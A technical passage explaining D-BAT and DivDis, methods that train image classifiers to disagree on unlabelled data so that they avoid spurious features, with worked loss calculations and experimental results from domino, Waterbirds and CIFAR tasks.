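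Averaging the networks' logits avoids having to choose between them, but the more confident network still determines the prediction, and networks tend to be more confident about features that are easy to learn. If the digit network gives an image of a 1 above an automobile a logit of +6 and the vehicle network gives it −2, the average is +2, so the ensemble classifies the image by its digit.

A few labelled images from outside the training data can be enough to choose between the models, though. On dominoes whose halves disagree, labelled by vehicle, the digit network is always wrong, so ten images would usually be enough to tell it from a network that recognizes the vehicle 70% of the time. Retraining a last layer takes more labelled images, because it has to fit many weights instead of comparing a few finished models. But someone still has to collect those ten images and decide that the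 vehicle is what counts. Unlabelled images are easier to collect, and some methods use them during training to find out where the models disagree.

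## Using unlabelled data to make models disagree

In training photographs of swans and brown bears, shape and colour predict the label equally well. Given an unlabelled photograph of a polar bear, a classifier that uses colour predicts "swan" and one that uses shape predicts "bear". The photograph doesn't show which prediction is right, but a training procedure can reward two models for making different predictions about it.

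Recombining the halves of the original dominoes adds two kinds of image on which the features conflict.

| Image | Answer from the digit | Answer from the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 above automobile | automobile class | automobile class |
| 1 above truck | truck class | truck class |
| 0 above truck | automobile class | truck class |
| 1 above automobile | truck class | automobile class |

Comparing predictions on the mismatched images also detects networks that rely on different strokes of the same digit, because they make the same prediction for a 0 above a truck. The penalty on aligned gradients can miss these networks.

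### A second model that contradicts the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, propose a method called D-BAT, short for "Diversity-By-disAgreement Training". It trains the first model in the ordinary way and then freezes it. The second model has to classify the labelled images correctly and contradict the first on the unlabelled ones. Its loss is the usual classification loss plus α times the average of

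A = −log[p₁·(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)·p₂]

over the unlabelled images, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the truck class. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the models would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

Suppose the first model uses the digit and assigns a probability of 0.95 to the truck class for an image of a 1 above an automobile. If the second model assigns 0.9, the chance of disagreement is 0.95·0.1 + 0.05·0.9 = 0.14, and A is 1.97. If the second model lowers its probability to 0.5, A falls to 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 0.15. The second model could lower A just as much by reversing the digit rule, but then it would misclassify every labelled image. If it uses the vehicle instead, it disagrees with the first model on the mismatched dominoes and still fits the labels.

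Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for an idealized case. Each input consists of two bits, c and s, which both equal the label in the labelled data. The first model has learned to output c. They assume that c and s always differ in the unlabelled data, with the two possible combinations equally common. If the second model fits the labels and minimizes A, it must then output s.

With two bits, only four rules fit the labels: answer c, answer s, answer 1 if both bits are 1, and answer 1 if either is. Only "answer s" contradicts the first model on both mismatched inputs. The theorem therefore depends heavily on there being just two features and no other way to disagree. It also doesn't establish whether gradient descent finds that rule.

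In the experiments, both models were versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network. The test images had random digits, and the lower half determined the label. The table gives the better model's accuracy in percent. In one setting, the unlabelled images came from the same source as the test images. In the other, their lower halves showed classes absent from training and testing, such as frogs and cats.

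| Lower half | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, unlabelled images of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Automobile or truck | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |

D-BAT thus made a network use the complex feature even though the digit predicted every training label. But for the photographs, 73.3% is not much better than the 68.9% that Shah and colleagues got from a linear classifier on the photographs alone, and it is well below GoogLeNet's 95.4%. The late networks in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* relied on the photograph about as much without any unlabelled data, but only after dozens of rounds of training.

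The drop to 58.0% illustrates a weakness that Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell from the labelled ones, the second model can learn to detect them and change its answers only on those images. On dominoes with frogs, it could reverse the digit rule when an image contains a frog and keep using the digit everywhere else. Large networks learn such tricks more easily, which is one reason Pagliardini and colleagues give for using values of α ranging from 1 down to 0.000001.

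They also tested D-BAT on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test whether a network can detect tumours in samples from a new hospital. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital, and to 88.8% with unlabelled images from another hospital. On photographs of household objects, the gain was within the margin of error. No simple feature was deliberately added to Camelyon17, so the gain there shows that D-BAT can help on real data, but not that it overcame simplicity bias.

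Two models that disagree can be useful even if nobody chooses between them. In the example above, their probabilities of 0.95 and 0.1 average to 0.525, so the combined prediction is uncertain. To test this, Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four networks on five classes of CIFAR-10 and showed them images from CIFAR-100, most of which belong to none of those classes. Plain ensembles often assigned their answer a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7. Accuracy on the original classes was almost the same, at 92% for plain ensembles and 91.2% for D-BAT. Training models to disagree therefore reduces the misplaced confidence that Shah and colleagues had attributed to simplicity bias.

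### Independent heads and a few labels

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, object that exact opposition is not the same as diversity, since a model that always reverses another model's answers uses the same features. Their method, DivDis, instead makes the models' answers statistically independent on the unlabelled images. It trains a single network with several output layers, called heads, that share all the earlier layers. The total loss is

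Σ classification loss of each head + λ₁·Σ mutual information of each pair + λ₂·Σ imbalance of each head.

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. It compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent:

I = Σ p(a, b)·log[p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))].

Suppose one head uses the digit, and the unlabelled set contains all four kinds of domino in equal numbers. The table shows four possible second heads.

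| Second head | Same answer as the first head | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Digit rule | always | 0.69 |
| Reversed digit rule | never | 0.69 |
| Vehicle rule | half the time | 0 |
| Always "truck class" | half the time | 0 |

The vehicle rule gets no penalty, while copying and reversing the digit rule get equal penalties. A head that gives the same answer for every unlabelled image also gets no penalty, because a constant answer carries no information about the other head's answers. The imbalance term discourages this by measuring how far the proportions of the head's answers are from chosen values, usually the label proportions in the training set. If the chosen proportions are equal, the constant head gets an imbalance penalty of 0.69.

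After this training, someone has to pick a head. Lee and colleagues sort the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree, ask for the labels of the top few, and keep the head that gets most of them right. On the dominoes, one label was enough. When they chose the images at random instead, about 32 labels were sufficient. They prove that

m = 2·(log 2N − log δ)/Δ²

random labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, if its error rate is lower than that of the next best by Δ. For two heads with accuracies of 75% and 50%, and δ = 0.05, this gives 141 labels, so the guarantee is much more cautious than practice requires. A person can also choose without new labels by looking at heat maps of the image regions that influence each head. On the dominoes, one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle.

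DivDis reached more than 75% accuracy on fully correlated dominoes, where ordinary training and two standard methods for reducing reliance on spurious features did no better than 50%. Lee and colleagues also removed all the counterexamples from the training sets of several benchmarks, so that the spurious feature predicted every label. On Waterbirds-CC, the version of Waterbirds made this way, worst-group accuracy was 82.4% with DivDis, compared with 34.8% for a plain ensemble of two networks and 33.4% for two networks trained with the gradient-alignment penalty. On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 71.5% with DivDis and 22.8% with ordinary training.

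The comparison gives DivDis an advantage because the other methods used no unlabelled images or sentences in which the features conflicted. Lee and colleagues expected those methods to fail for that reason. DivDis had a similar advantage when it did better with four labels than last-layer retraining did with 128, because it also used a whole validation set of unlabelled images. On Camelyon17, where the competing methods did use unlabelled data, DivDis reached 90.4% and the best of the others reached 86.7%.

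The method did not help everywhere. On photographs of faces in which high cheekbones predicted wavy hair perfectly, its worst-group accuracy was 67.1%, below the 71.9% of ordinary training. The gain was small on chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of whom already had a drain in place as treatment. For patients without a drain, the area under the curve (here a measure of how well the scores separate sick from healthy patients) rose from 0.717 to 0.737. For this result, Lee and colleagues selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain. This selection needs no diagnoses, but someone must know that drains are the problem.

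DivDis can also find more than two features. Lee and colleagues compared a four-headed network with 16 separate networks trained under the gradient-alignment penalty, using the four-part collages from *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the best head or network for each feature. The last column shows the accuracy after training with labels that only that feature predicts.

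| Feature | 16 networks, gradient penalty | DivDis, 4 heads | Best achievable in this setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 96.6 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| House number | 72.1 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Clothing | 64.6 | 66.1 | 77.4 |
| Photograph | 58.4 | 53.4 | 68.7 |

DivDis did about as well with far fewer weights, but it barely learned the photograph, the hardest feature to learn. Requiring independent predictions on unlabelled images removes the reward for using the digit again, but the photograph is still harder to learn than the house number or the clothing.

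### How many of the unlabelled cases conflict

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested how both methods depend on the unlabelled data. ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) They describe the unlabelled data by its spurious ratio r, the share of cases in which the spurious feature indicates the correct label. The ratio is 0 if every domino is mismatched, 0.5 if digits and vehicles are unrelated, and 1 if they always match, as in the training set.

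D-BAT's loss is best suited to r = 0, because it rewards disagreement on every unlabelled image. At r = 0.5, half of the unlabelled dominoes are matched, and on those the loss penalizes the vehicle rule for agreeing with the digit rule. Suppose again that the first model gives its answers a probability of 0.95 and the second gives its own 0.9. A second model that uses the vehicle has a classification loss of 0.11 and an average A of 1.06. One that reverses the digit rule gets every label wrong, so its classification loss is 2.30, but its average A is only 0.15. Once α exceeds about 2.4, the reversed rule has the lower total loss.

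DivDis has the opposite problem. At r = 0, the vehicle rule contradicts the digit rule on every unlabelled image, so each answer determines the other. The mutual information is 0.69, as high as if the second head had copied the first. The two rules are independent only at r = 0.5.

Benoit and colleagues prove a version of this for points in a square, where the only possible boundaries are straight lines through the centre. The correct boundary is vertical and the spurious one is horizontal, and the labelled points lie in the two corners where both give the same answer. If the first model learns the horizontal boundary, as they assume, D-BAT's second model finds the vertical one at r = 0 and the horizontal one with the answers reversed at r = 0.5.

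For DivDis, they analyse a variant that trains one model after the other. The second model's boundary is tilted from the vertical by the angle whose tangent is (1 − 2r)/(1 − r), which is 45° at r = 0, about 34° at r = 0.25, and 0° at r = 0.5. If points were spread evenly over the square, these boundaries would classify 75%, 83% and 100% of them correctly. DivDis therefore fails gradually. In the proof for D-BAT, the failure is abrupt because the models are assumed to be always completely certain, so agreeing on a single unlabelled point makes the loss infinite. In their simulations, however, D-BAT's boundary also turned gradually.

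On dominoes with LeNet, D-BAT did best at r = 0 and DivDis at r = 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from the best mix. Benoit and colleagues used α = 5 for D-BAT, which is high enough to favour the reversed rule in the calculation above. Pagliardini and colleagues never went above 1, which may be why they got useful results with random digits. Even when Benoit and colleagues chose the best α for each mix, the two methods did best on different mixes.

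The exact mix mattered much less on photographs of faces, where hair colour was the label and gender was the spurious feature. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| DivDis, one model after the other | 84.8 | 86.1 | 73.2 |

Here accuracy differed by less than two points between r = 0 and r = 0.5, while removing all the conflicting cases lowered it by at least eight. Having some conflicting cases evidently mattered more than having the ideal share of them.

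At r = 1, the unlabelled images add no information to the training set. The digit rule and the vehicle rule give every image the same label, so a second model can disagree with the first only by making mistakes. On dominoes, both methods fell to chance accuracy as r approached 1. Unlabelled data collected in the same way as the training set is therefore of limited use. For example, more photographs from a place without polar bears would not help a classifier that relies on colour.

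### Different from one another and all wrong

Even with plenty of conflicting cases, disagreement by itself is a weak constraint. A large network can fit the labelled images and give almost any combination of answers to the unlabelled ones. With two classes and 100 unlabelled images, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and most don't correspond to any feature.

A diverse set of models may not include an accurate one. Suppose four unlabelled images show an automobile, an automobile, a truck and a truck, so the correct labels are AATT. Seven classifiers could label them AAAA, TTTT, ATAT, TATA, ATTA, TAAT and TTAA. Any two of these classifiers agree on at most half of the images, so they count as diverse, yet six of them are right on only two images and the seventh on none. Using a construction from the theory of error-correcting codes, Benoit and colleagues prove that for N unlabelled images there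 can be 2N − 1 classifiers (1,999 for 1,000 images) that all fit the training set and agree pairwise on at most half of the unlabelled images, while none is right on more than half of them.

The proof shows only that such sets of classifiers exist. To see what training produces, Benoit and colleagues divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and added a spurious rule that matched the grouping on every training image. They trained classifiers with D-BAT and DivDis, then measured how learnable each classifier was by training two new networks on its answers, from different random weights, and counting how often the two agreed on further images. The agreement was 82% for D-BAT and 81% for DivDis, compared with 83% for the true grouping and 63% for random answers on the unlabelled images. The classifiers found by both methods had therefore learned regular patterns that networks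 pick up easily.

Those patterns were mostly the wrong ones, since the classifiers were right on only 60.1% and 57.3% of new images. The network's biases kept the methods from producing arbitrary answers but did not lead them to the intended grouping. Simplicity bias therefore still affects the second model after the first has learned the simplest feature. The second model learns whichever remaining rule is easy for it and differs enough from the first model's rule. Pagliardini and colleagues also describe this as their aim, which is to find a useful rule among the simplest few.

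### Architecture and pretraining

Which rules are easy to learn depends on the network's architecture and on what it learned in pretraining. Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, five of which appear in the table. ViT stands for vision transformer, and MoCo-v2 and DINO are methods of pretraining on images without labels. All figures are percentages. Those for Waterbirds-CC are worst-group accuracies, and those for Office-Home are average accuracies on photographs of 65 kinds of object, after training on product pictures and clip art.

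| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC: ordinary / D-BAT / DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary / D-BAT / DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6 / 15.0 / 25.0 | 10.4 / 9.5 / 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with labels | 30.1 / 67.7 / 70.5 | 58.3 / 58.2 / 55.9 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 / 36.1 / 49.4 | 25.2 / 27.1 / 28.3 |
| ViT, ImageNet with labels | 33.1 / 57.2 / 22.7 | 75.9 / 79.2 / 70.7 |
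| ViT, DINO | 9.2 / 47.6 / 11.2 | 55.5 / 61.6 / 10.3 |

Without pretraining, neither method came close to solving Waterbirds-CC. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet images, both more than doubled the accuracy of ordinary training. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that this network could already recognize birds, so the second model only had to use features the network already had. On Office-Home, the choice of network mattered far more than the method, and DivDis was often worse than ordinary training. With the ResNet-50, DivDis also scored below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues had reported. Benoit and colleagues used a different build of the dataset and switched off the random alterations of training images, which may explain the difference.

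Training more models did not make up for a less suitable network. With the second-best network for each method, the best accuracy on Waterbirds-CC stayed at 57.1% for D-BAT and between 48% and 52% for DivDis as the number of models rose from two to five. With up to 64 heads, DivDis got worse, possibly because its penalty averages over all pairs of heads and so constrains each pair less. Four heads had done better than two on the collages, but Lee and colleagues knew that those images contained four features.

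Changing only the unlabelled data can change which network performs best. Benoit and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 task with two spurious rules, one that a fully connected network tends to learn and one that a ResNet-18 tends to learn. Both rules matched the true label on every training image. When the unlabelled images all conflicted with the first rule and were balanced on the second, D-BAT reached 89.2% with the fully connected network and 56.7% with the ResNet-18. When they swapped the two rules' roles in the unlabelled images, D-BAT reached 55.4% and 77.0%. D-BAT trains its second model to disagree with the first, so the unlabelled images have to conflict with the rule that the network tends to learn. Someone collecting unlabelled images for D-BAT would therefore need to know which rule that is, or try several networks and compare them on labelled examples.
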